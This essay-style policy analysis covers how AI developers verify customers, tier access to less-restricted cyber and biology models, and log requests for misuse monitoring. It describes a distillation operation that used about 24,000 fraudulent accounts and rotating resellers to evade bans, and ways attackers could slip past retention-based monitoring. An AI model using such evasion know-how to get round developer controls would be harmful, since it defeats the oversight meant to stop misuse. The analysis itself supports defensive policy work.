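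Renewed checks should detect changes that a login cannot, such as a company's sale to a new owner or an employee's move to another job. OpenAI mostly relies on customers to report these changes. That works for a bank with a compliance department, but a customer who has turned malicious will not report it. Some events do lead to a new check. For example, if a member switches off the required security settings, OpenAI can withdraw the approval, and the member has to verify their identity and apply again.

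Renewal can also harm honest users. OpenAI admitted to a technical fault in its verification process, removed some individual members' access because of it, and asked them to reapply. It apologised, but judged the new applications under its current requirements and did not promise to restore anyone's access. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or tell the applicant which checks led to it. Developers could avoid some of this by letting customers keep their access during a routine recheck and suspending it only when they have a specific reason for concern.

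### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

In the best-documented case of customers getting past a developer's controls, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 23 February 2026). Anthropic said the laboratories were using the exchanges for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms did not allow the laboratories to distill Claude.

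| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Data attached to requests, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Data attached to requests, which matched senior employees' public profiles |
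| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Data attached to requests, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The laboratories reached Claude through resellers, companies that buy access and sell it to others. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. The accounts used Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and whenever Anthropic banned one, another replaced it. Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges, which could look normal for a busy programmer. Anthropic noticed the copying when it compared accounts and found the same narrow kinds of prompt repeated many times. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic.

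The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company competes with all three laboratories. It also used the disclosure to argue for US export controls on AI chips. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This gives Anthropic's account some support, but OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

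Anthropic responded to the case by tightening verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programs, which it called the most commonly exploited routes to a fraudulent account. A special route for trusted people is worth more to an impostor than an ordinary account, so it needs better checks. The case does not show that identity documents fail, since Anthropic only began asking Claude users for them in April.

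Stricter checks would have made this operation much more expensive. OpenAI introduced a rule in 2025 that one identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. If every account had needed its own verified organisation, the largest reseller would have had to find more than 20,000 people willing to lend their documents, or steal that many documents and get them past the liveness test. It would have needed new documents after each round of bans.

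But a person who wants one working exploit needs only one account. Identity checks are therefore much better at stopping large-scale copying than a single serious attack. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as one safeguard among several.

All three developers forbid customers in their cyber programs to resell access. The ban is hard to enforce against a customer who lied to get the contract, and a developer may see only one verified company sending a large number of requests. Where OpenAI allows partners to serve their own clients, the partner is in the best position to know who those clients are, so OpenAI would have to verify that the partner is checking them properly.

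### Letting someone else do the checking

Organisations other than developers could also examine customers. Feldman and colleagues propose that universities, hospitals and companies vouch for their own researchers who want to use biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins. They argue that providers should assess the user because nobody can reliably predict whether a new protein design would be dangerous, and comparing it with known pathogens misses anything truly new.

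Their scheme has three tiers:

- **Institutional approval.** Researchers apply through their institution, which confirms their identity, role and purpose. The provider decides which institutions to trust, and asks for more as the tool becomes more dangerous.
- **Screening of results.** Software compares what the tool generates with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The provider can hold back a suspicious result until a person has reviewed it.
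- **Monitoring over time.** The provider looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the declared research, and a person decides whether to suspend anyone.

An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool could lose access for its entire staff. Providers would also share lists of those they had excluded, so that a banned user could not move to a competitor. Researchers without an institution could ask one to sponsor them, and the sponsor would be responsible for what they did. Feldman and colleagues think providers could start at once through their terms of service, with no new law.

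The plan makes good use of the fact that a university knows far more about its researchers than a distant software company does. The university has interviewed them, trained them and often reviewed their experiments for safety. But it sees little of what they do with the tool. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave monitoring of that use to the provider. They do not want either side to carry the whole responsibility.

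But the scheme fits biology better than cybersecurity. Feldman and colleagues argue that few people outside an institution have good reason to use tools that could help design a pandemic agent, and that most designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory. They contrast these tools with general-purpose language models, which many people use legitimately. Security researchers need only a computer, and many honest ones work alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both take applications from individuals, which a strict system of institutional approval would not allow. Sponsorship could help here. For example, a software project could vouch for outsiders who have reported flaws to it. The two partners might ask their larger clients to vouch for outsiders in the same way.

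Cloud companies could also check who the customer is. Developers need enormous computing power to train a frontier model, and many rent it. A cloud company can limit how much a customer uses or suspend the customer at any time, whereas a chip seller loses control of a chip once it is sold. The cloud company can also apply the most demanding checks only to very large projects.

The US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers in January 2024. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that providers would have to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and try to identify the beneficial owners. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, with details of the computing power, the dates and the customer's security practices. The government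 could order a provider to close a dangerous customer's account. The rule would also cover resellers, so a customer could not avoid it by renting through a middleman.

Allison and Triolo doubted that providers could verify all this. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses, but it would probably have to rely on the customer to report how it tests a model or whether hackers have broken in. They also expected foreign governments to resent a system that sent their companies' secrets to Washington and let American officials cut those companies off. French experts had already warned President Macron that the plan could strengthen American dominance. Allison and Triolo suggested that companies report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another.

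The department meant to issue final rules by the end of 2024. The plan was based partly on Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It was also based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which told the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

Such a rule would also apply to people who rent servers to run open-weight models. The reporting duty would not, because it concerns only training, but the provider would still have a record of who they were if an investigator later needed it.

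### What the comparison with banks supports

Feldman and colleagues base part of their case on banking. They point out that banks verify every customer and monitor transactions, yet payment systems process huge numbers of transactions around the world each day. They conclude that checks in proportion to the risk need not disrupt honest business.

That is good evidence that KYC can work on a very large scale and that most customers put up with it, but it doesn't show how much crime the checks prevent. To find that out, researchers would have to estimate how much money criminals would have moved without the checks, and how much of it they moved anyway by other means. They can't get either estimate from a count of rejected customers or suspicious-transaction reports, because it includes honest people and misses criminals who evade the checks. AI developers face the same problem when they cite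 the number of accounts they have banned.

The comparison may also make AI developers' checks look better than they are. Banks have a legal duty to report suspicious transactions and authorised ways to share information about suspects. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their checks by choice and can change them. Investigators can sometimes follow stolen money to another bank and freeze it there, but nobody can do that with an exploit. Late discovery is therefore worse in AI than in banking, unless the harm builds up slowly, as it does with distillation.

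Banks combine identity checks with monitoring because, as Feldman and colleagues argue, neither is adequate alone. This lesson does not depend on an estimate of how much crime banks prevent. A bank that checked passports but ignored transactions would miss a customer who gradually turned to crime. Without the identity check, it could see a crime in the transactions but would not know whom to hold responsible.

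## Setting tiers of permission

Once a developer has checked a customer, it has to decide what the customer may do with the model. A tiered system settles this in advance by matching each level of evidence to a level of permission. For example, an ordinary account gets the standard model, while a verified security team gets one that will write exploits.

A customer in a higher tier can get a model that refuses fewer requests, or a variant trained for their work. The developer can also raise their usage limits, which matters when a search for flaws runs for days, or give them new models early. These are separate decisions, so a customer might get early access to a model that still refuses to write exploits.

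### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity

When OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026, teams that needed more access than the identity check gave them could ask to join an invitation-only program for more permissive models. In April OpenAI announced it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the new higher tiers could get GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 that refuses fewer requests. It could analyse compiled software, the form in which companies usually ship programs, without the source code. At first only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use it.

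Frontier models still frequently refused defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the software that blocks requests to general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less.

The training matters far more for advanced work, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows. OpenAI wrote a test made up only of requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with an ordinary account and 2.0% with Blue. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber completed 57.3%, and the new GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. Someone hired to break into clients' systems would therefore gain almost nothing from Blue, though it may still help with everyday defence, which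 the test didn't cover.

GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the specialist model, is more permissive than Sol but not always more capable. It beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one test. In a harder test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol did best at the standard length, and it also scored higher at finding and reporting flaws. In May, OpenAI had described GPT‑5.5‑Cyber as mainly more permissive, not much more capable.

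At the end of November, OpenAI listed these permissions:

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 and GPT‑6.2 models | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
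| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, which by itself does not reduce refusals from the newest general-purpose models. A verified researcher who works alone therefore gets the same refusals from GPT‑6.2 Astra as an unverified user. With GPT‑6 Astra and the GPT‑6.1 models, an employee who has Blue can get fewer refusals if their employer is approved for Red. In November, OpenAI was working on extending Blue to Astra for everyone in that tier.

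After approval, the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular employees or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then also switch them on for a request. So a bank can limit the reduced refusals to its security team, even if thousands of other employees use the same models.

GPT‑6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is the most restricted model in the table. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* states that the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set for a test. Customers that use zero data retention must also set up an additional safety process before they can use the model, which makes monitoring a condition of access at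 this level.

### OpenAI's tiers for biology

OpenAI runs separate programs for biology because a company that can test software safely may not know how to handle pathogens. In April 2026 it offered GPT‑Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to selected enterprise customers such as Amgen and Moderna. Applicants had to work on improving human health, do legitimate research, and have strong security and governance controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

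In June OpenAI opened the program to eligible organisations worldwide. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that those without an Enterprise account could use a workspace that OpenAI manages. This lets smaller organisations join, because OpenAI handles some of the administration that a large customer would do itself.

The program now has two tiers, Rosalind Research and Rosalind Discovery, each with its own models and biological safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the company decides which tier an organisation qualifies for based on its application. Laboratories at US universities can apply through an academic plan, which doesn't include API access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another route, for vetted organisations whose biologists need fewer restrictions on general-purpose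 models.

### Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos

Anthropic still uses one model for both of its main tiers, the public Fable and the restricted Mythos. Fable differs from Mythos in its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

When Fable 5 launched in June, its safeguards passed requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. The user still gets an answer, but it is worse if the task is hard. Mythos 5 scored 78% on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench, against 40% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

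Because the two versions share one model, Anthropic can lift safeguards for one subject at a time. The Decoder also reported that Anthropic planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. Someone who stole a biologist's account would get no extra help with hacking a bank. But anyone who bypasses Fable's safeguards may reach the abilities of Mythos, which was the fear behind the June shutdown. OpenAI's separate models reduce this problem only a little, since the general-purpose Sol comes close to or beats GPT‑5.6‑Cyber on some tests.

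Organisations first got access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose members that defend important software and infrastructure, and later worked with the US government on the program. Published counts of its members vary. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number at about 40 in April, whereas TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* reported that about 150 organisations had received the April preview. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* put the total at roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, after an expansion in early June.

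Since then Anthropic has moved from choosing partners towards taking applications. In September its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it had developed with the US government, was open by invitation to selected US organisations, as Research & Development World reported. By November organisations could apply to this program or to the Cyber Verification Program. Security teams can also use the cyber program to get advanced capabilities on the less powerful Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

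### Admission and removal

In April OpenAI promised to use "clear, objective criteria" instead of deciding arbitrarily who gets access. An identity check or a hardware key comes close to that standard. But OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, and two reviewers could easily disagree about that. A famous security company can point to products that protect millions of people, while an unknown firm may do equally careful work that only its clients know about.

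Access decisions in biology also mix evidence and judgement. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements. The company considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls, among other signs of good governance. These are relevant to misuse and the applicant can improve them, but it can do little about a reviewer's opinion of how important its research is.

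The rules on removal are less complete. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak gives a precise deadline for hardware keys, and it forbids members to break into systems without permission or exceed the permission they have. But it doesn't explain how serious a violation has to be before OpenAI removes a member, or whether a whole company would lose its tier because of one employee's misuse. A bank that builds its security work around Red would want to know both before it signs.

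### Using verification to settle ambiguous requests

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the general case for tiers. Its example of a dual-use request is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so might someone who wants to modify a virus to evade the immune system. A model with access only to the text of the request cannot reliably distinguish between them, because a malicious user can lie about who they are or why they are asking.

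Wybitul proposes that developers sort answers into categories and decide what proof each category requires. In biology, anyone could get basic knowledge. Users would have to verify their identity for instructions on CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and show a biosafety certificate for details about viral surface proteins. While the model generates an answer, a classifier would identify its category and the system would check the user's credentials. If a required credential is missing, the system would refuse and tell the user which one is needed. When the classification is uncertain, the system could let the answer through but log it more closely.

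For requests that models already refuse, the proposal can only help honest users, because they can still accept the refusal but can also choose to be verified. That option can matter in an emergency. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller, an architect at the security company Illumio, says that staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were unable to use frontier models while responding to a security incident. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue closes that gap.

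Wybitul also wants verification for some requests that models now answer, to stop decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden question into parts that each look innocent. If the system refuses the sensitive parts by default, the attacker needs genuine credentials, not just clever wording. This would inconvenience honest users, but Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. Identity services cost less than $2 per person.

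The 0.85% figure is an average over everyone who uses the model. The rule would be a small burden on the public, but a virologist without the right certificate would trigger it throughout the working day. The figure is also a poor guide to cybersecurity, where a request to repair code can look much like a request to attack it, so a rule broad enough to catch the dangerous requests would catch more ordinary work.

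Wybitul's claim that safety need not suffer depends on credentials keeping out nearly all attackers. A biosafety certificate shows that someone has learned to handle dangerous material, but not what they want to do with it. In cybersecurity, permission also depends on the target. A tester with excellent credentials may be authorised to attack a client's server, but would commit a crime by using the same technique on another company without permission. To tell the two apart, someone has to compare the tester's requests with the client's authorisation. Deployers therefore need monitoring to catch much of the misuse that checking identities and credentials can't prevent.

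The tiers in use are also coarser than Wybitul's categories. Wybitul considered separate models for different users safe but impractical, because a developer might need dozens of them. OpenAI has made the approach workable by keeping only a few specialist models, so a company that needs help with one advanced technique gets a model that will help with many. Wybitul's paper also describes a more precise but still theoretical method, which would store each kind of dangerous knowledge in its own part of a model and run that part only for authorised users.

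### Giving defenders a head start

Another argument for tiers is that defenders should get stronger tools than attackers, or get them sooner. Supporters call this differential access. They complain that developers ask how criminals could misuse a capability but seldom ask which defenders could use it safely.

Under this approach, a developer first chooses a goal, such as repairing flaws in open-source software that thousands of companies rely on. It then looks for people who can achieve that goal and considers how many others depend on their work and how safely they can handle the model. The developer would restrict access more as models become more dangerous, promoting wide use of weak models and giving only a few defenders access to the most dangerous ones.

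The two criteria can conflict. A hospital is important, but it may have no security team to keep a powerful model out of the wrong hands. A trusted company can then use the model on the hospital's behalf, as in OpenAI's partner program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture and the security companies NCC Group and CrowdStrike among the partners. The partners' clients never get access to the underlying model.

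There is some evidence that early access helps people find serious flaws. OpenAI used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine. OpenAI reported the problem, and Google fixed it. OpenAI also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. When it announced this in August, it was still working with others on disclosure and repairs.

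Those 400 flaws show the limit of a head start. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but nobody has fixed, and open-weight models may catch up within months. Supporters of differential access should therefore count the repairs completed before then, not the flaws found or organisations admitted. If repairs are the bottleneck, the people who maintain the software should be among the first to get access, and they should also get money and staff to help them.

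### Who should set the list

Developers know their models best, but because they also sell them, they may treat an important customer more leniently than a rival's supplier. In 2026 the US government took over part of the decision about access.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI in June that relied heavily on voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. The administration also influenced who could use them by approving the first customers for GPT‑5.6 Sol and for Mythos 5 when it returned. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

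In April, before the order, OpenAI had objected to making central approval a general rule. It wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred to rely on verification and other evidence of trust. The objection is reasonable, because officials can't examine every small company that wants to protect its software. But it also applies to OpenAI, whose staff centrally decide who gets the best tools when they choose which companies get Red or GPT‑6 Cyber.

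In early August the administration discussed its testing framework with executives from the leading AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities and exempts open-weight models from US companies. People familiar with the plan told Ramkumar that companies and officials might disagree about which models count as state of the art. Testing is voluntary, but industry executives considered skipping it risky.

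Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the government kept many details of the process confidential. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework it had finalised in August. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right had demanded publication, and noted that large companies had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not.

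The government also has a "trusted partner" program, whose members can use the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership one of the most coveted tickets in corporate America and described confusion about it outside the administration. A company can't prepare for criteria it has never seen, and if officials reject it, it can't tell whether they found a security problem or preferred someone else. Some secrecy is reasonable, such as about intelligence on a particular applicant, but officials can still publish the general rules.

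By November, OpenAI and Anthropic were taking applications for their own programs. As of early December, it remains unclear how much say the government has in individual decisions. Early access through the trusted partner program could still be valuable whenever a new model appears.

Whoever controls the list may also decide who can test the model. OpenAI announced that it gave GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart for testing in April. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of testing Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, the first time it had excluded the institute. Outside testers need a place on the list that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the company whose model they are testing.

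In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, define the tiers. Their model has three, from open educational systems to frontier models that only vetted organisations can use and whose every use is recorded. They argue that developers can act quickly but lack independent verification, and that legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and crude. An independent body could publish the evidence that each tier requires.

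Such a body wouldn't have to examine every customer. Developers could process applications under its published criteria, since they can make routine decisions quickly, and the body could review samples of those decisions and hear appeals from rejected firms. The government could still exclude an applicant on security grounds. This arrangement would only work if the body had enough technical staff to revise the criteria as quickly as new models appear.

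### Placing four applicants

The criteria for access can matter more than who applies them. In the invented example below, a developer offers an ordinary tier, a middle tier with fewer refusals, and a top tier with a specialist model. A large bank, a two-person security firm, a university laboratory and a reseller all want the top tier.

A developer that looks only at identity checks who the applicant is and whether they have a good record. If it looks only at monitoring capacity, it checks whether the developer or the customer can trace each request to a person, notice misuse and stop it. The monitor must not be the person who sent the request.

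| Applicant | Tier by identity alone | Tier by monitoring capacity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Top | Top with searchable logs; ordinary if it allows no stored record |
| Two-person security firm | Middle | Top, if the developer can store and review its requests |
| University laboratory | Top | Ordinary while its members share one login |
| Reseller | Middle | Ordinary while its customers are hidden |

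The bank has a licence, a long history, a security department, and staff who can investigate alerts and confine an AI agent to a test network. As Goller pointed out, the customer's own infrastructure has to enforce limits on what an agent can reach. But however well known the bank is, nobody can look for a pattern in its requests if it refuses to let anyone store them.

The security firm's two people can prove their identities with passports, but the firm has a short track record. Proof of identity alone puts it in the middle tier, which is of little use for its work. If its clients agree, the firm can give the developer complete usage logs under two separate logins, along with the written authorisation for each test. The developer would then know more about the firm's work than about the work of a bank that keeps everything private.

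**The laboratory** has the university's backing and an approved biosafety plan. Its 30 members, including students who leave every year, share one API key, and nobody reads the logs. The biosafety committee reviews the laboratory's experiments but not its prompts. The laboratory could fix much of this cheaply by giving each member an account and naming someone outside the group to review alerts.

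**The reseller** is a registered company with identifiable owners, so it passes the same checks as the security firm. But the developer learns nothing from those checks about the people who will use the model. The reseller could reach the middle tier by checking its customers, attaching a stable code to each customer's requests and letting the developer audit its checks. In practice, OpenAI bans resale, so a reseller with security experts could instead apply to the partner program and do the security work for its customers.

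Monitoring capacity therefore moves the firm to a higher tier and the laboratory and reseller to lower ones, while the bank's tier depends on its terms. But setting tiers by monitoring capacity alone would be dangerous, because a front company for a criminal group could agree to full logging, obtain one working exploit and disappear before anyone reviewed the record.

A cautious developer could give each applicant the lower of its two results. The bank would then reach the top tier if it accepted logging, but the firm would stay in the middle because of its short record. To move up, the two partners would need better evidence of who they are, such as references from clients or a history of reporting flaws to the companies affected. The developer should tell them so when it turns them down, because they can collect that evidence without hiring anyone.

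## Deciding what must be logged and who holds the logs

The bank in the last example gets top-tier access only if it accepts logging. Before it agrees, its lawyers and security staff will want to know what is logged, who keeps the logs and who can open them. Depending on the answers, two developers that both ask for 30 days of logs could expose the bank to very different risks.

### The choices in a logging rule

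Anyone who writes a logging rule has to decide:

- what the log records, such as prompts, responses, the actions of AI agents and the identity of the user;
- how long the records last;
- whose computers store them;
- who holds the encryption keys;
- who may read them, and whether "who" includes software;
- who receives an alert, and what they must do about it.

When a person chats with a model, logging the prompts and responses is enough for most purposes. An AI agent also acts, for example by running commands on a server. The developer's log then contains the command the model requested and the result the customer's software sent back, but anything else that happened on the server appears only in the customer's records. The developer's log often lacks users' names too. If it identifies each user only by a code, the customer has to keep the list that links codes to people, or nobody can follow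 up an alert.

A long retention period lets monitors connect requests that are weeks apart, but it also leaves more data for a thief to steal. Attackers who know the period can evade it by spacing out related requests. Under a 30-day rule, a request from 1 March has been deleted by the time a related one arrives on 5 April. Anthropic argues that it must store data for "a meaningful period of time". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company does not claim this period has to be 30 days.

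Who stores a log and who holds the key to it are separate choices. A developer can store a customer's encrypted log without being able to read it, provided only the customer has the key. The customer can also store the log and let the developer's software open it. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, advises companies to find out which arrangement they are agreeing to, because each requires them to trust the developer in a different way.

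Where logs are stored can also matter in court. In 2025, the court in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with ZDR, because it had never kept their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

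The same article warns against reading too much into promises that no employee can see the data. Those promises don't cover the company's software, which has to decrypt a record to check it for misuse.

Anthropic deletes most content covered by its 30-day rule on schedule. If content is flagged, however, Anthropic can keep it for up to two years under its general policy, and approved reviewers can read it. Legitimate security work often resembles an attack, so the two-year limit may matter more to a security firm than the 30-day rule.

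### Where visibility already decides access

OpenAI warned in April that its permissive security models might come with limits for customers who use zero data retention (ZDR) and for those who connect through a third-party platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose. A bank that uses OpenAI models through a cloud company under ZDR fits both descriptions. OpenAI described these limits only as possible, but it does require ZDR customers to go through an extra safety process for GPT‑6 Cyber.

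Anthropic's 30-day rule of 9 June covers far more customers, because it includes the public Fable models on every platform. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR), some of them in contracts. They could keep that for older models but had to switch retention on to use the new ones.

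How widely customers had to turn on retention depended on the platform. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic can turn it on for one workspace, a separately managed part of their account, and keep ZDR in the others. On Microsoft Foundry the setting covers a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with ZDR has to create a second subscription for the new models, according to Anthropic's instructions. The bank could therefore let its security team use Fable with logging while its lawyers stayed on an older model without logging, but its most sensitive work would then get the weaker model.

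### The dispute over Amazon Bedrock

The strongest objections came from customers of Amazon Bedrock. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, prompts and responses for every earlier model on the service had stayed inside AWS, where the models' developers never saw them. Many companies had approved Bedrock because of that guarantee. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, they had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which sent prompts and responses to Anthropic to be kept for 30 days and allowed human review. AWS told customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

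Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that this destroyed Bedrock's main attraction, its position as a neutral party between companies and model developers. Regulated customers now had to treat Anthropic as another company that handles their data, which meant changing contracts, updating the list of such companies they give their own clients, and checking the legal basis for each use. Farris also worried that US authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic. On Reddit, a German user predicted that many companies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe would refuse.

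Farris criticised the launch as well as the rule. The data-sharing setting became available in the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. Administrators could block it across a whole organisation, but AWS put the instructions in a subsection of its documentation that it did not announce. AWS also recorded changes to the setting under a different heading from ordinary Bedrock activity, so many companies' security tools would have missed them. An employee with the right permissions could have turned on sharing for an entire account without the security team noticing.

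Anthropic withdrew both models three days later because of the US export order, but the setting stayed on for customers who had turned it on. InfoQ advised them to restore their earlier protection. AWS recommended that customers put Fable 5 in its own project and leave their other work under zero retention.

Where data goes on Bedrock is hard to establish because statements from AWS and Anthropic conflict. Anthropic states in its instructions that retained data "stays in AWS", as it did in a July version. AWS also states in its current documentation that it does not pass stored traffic to the developer. Either the companies changed the arrangement soon after the launch, or one of the descriptions was wrong. Customers would be wise to get written confirmation from both companies of where their data currently goes.

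### Anthropic's reasons and the customers who stayed away

Anthropic's main reason is still the need to link requests. In September it added that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous months, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. Anthropic says such theft is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour, since a thief with a valid key looks like the customer. It also wants to catch agents that do damage nobody instructed them to do. It denies that it wanted the data for training and says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

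In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic called the rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic probably believes its own argument, since it accepted those risks, but the argument could still be wrong.

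Some customers stayed away because of data retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions. Anthropic says that many of the companies it consulted, especially regulated ones, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* summarises a September report by The Information that names larger companies. Some had limited which models their employees could use and for which tasks because they feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would train models on their intellectual property, a different complaint from the one about storage. Neither developer trains on business customers' content by default, but both collect metadata about how customers use the service, and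 customers complained that they could not tell what it includes. A logging rule that explicitly bans training on the logs would answer part of this objection, but a company that doesn't want its source code on anyone else's servers would still refuse.

OpenAI announced its alternative on 19 August, and a day later Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed the change on 1 September. It also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until its new system was ready, and later added Fable 5.2. This exception covers customers' internal business applications, and providers of certain products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the exception at any time, and classifiers still check each request as it arrives.

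The exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. Anthropic has let selected customers use its strongest public models without keeping the records it needs to link their requests. It may consider these customers unlikely to attack anyone, but attackers can steal their credentials, and Anthropic gave stolen credentials as a reason for keeping logs. Commercial pressure probably explains the exception better than a low risk of misuse does.

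### Two routes from request to alert

OpenAI addresses the problem with Private Safety Processing (PSP), and Anthropic with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Under both, the developer no longer holds the log, and software searches it. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that such software should notice, for example, when someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. That person could be an employee of the bank.

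With PSP, OpenAI's existing safety systems first examine each exchange separately. If a classifier flags an exchange for closer review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index showing where the record is, but no copy. According to Convective's description of OpenAI's implementation guide, OpenAI's key alone can't open the record if the bank has also set up its own key.

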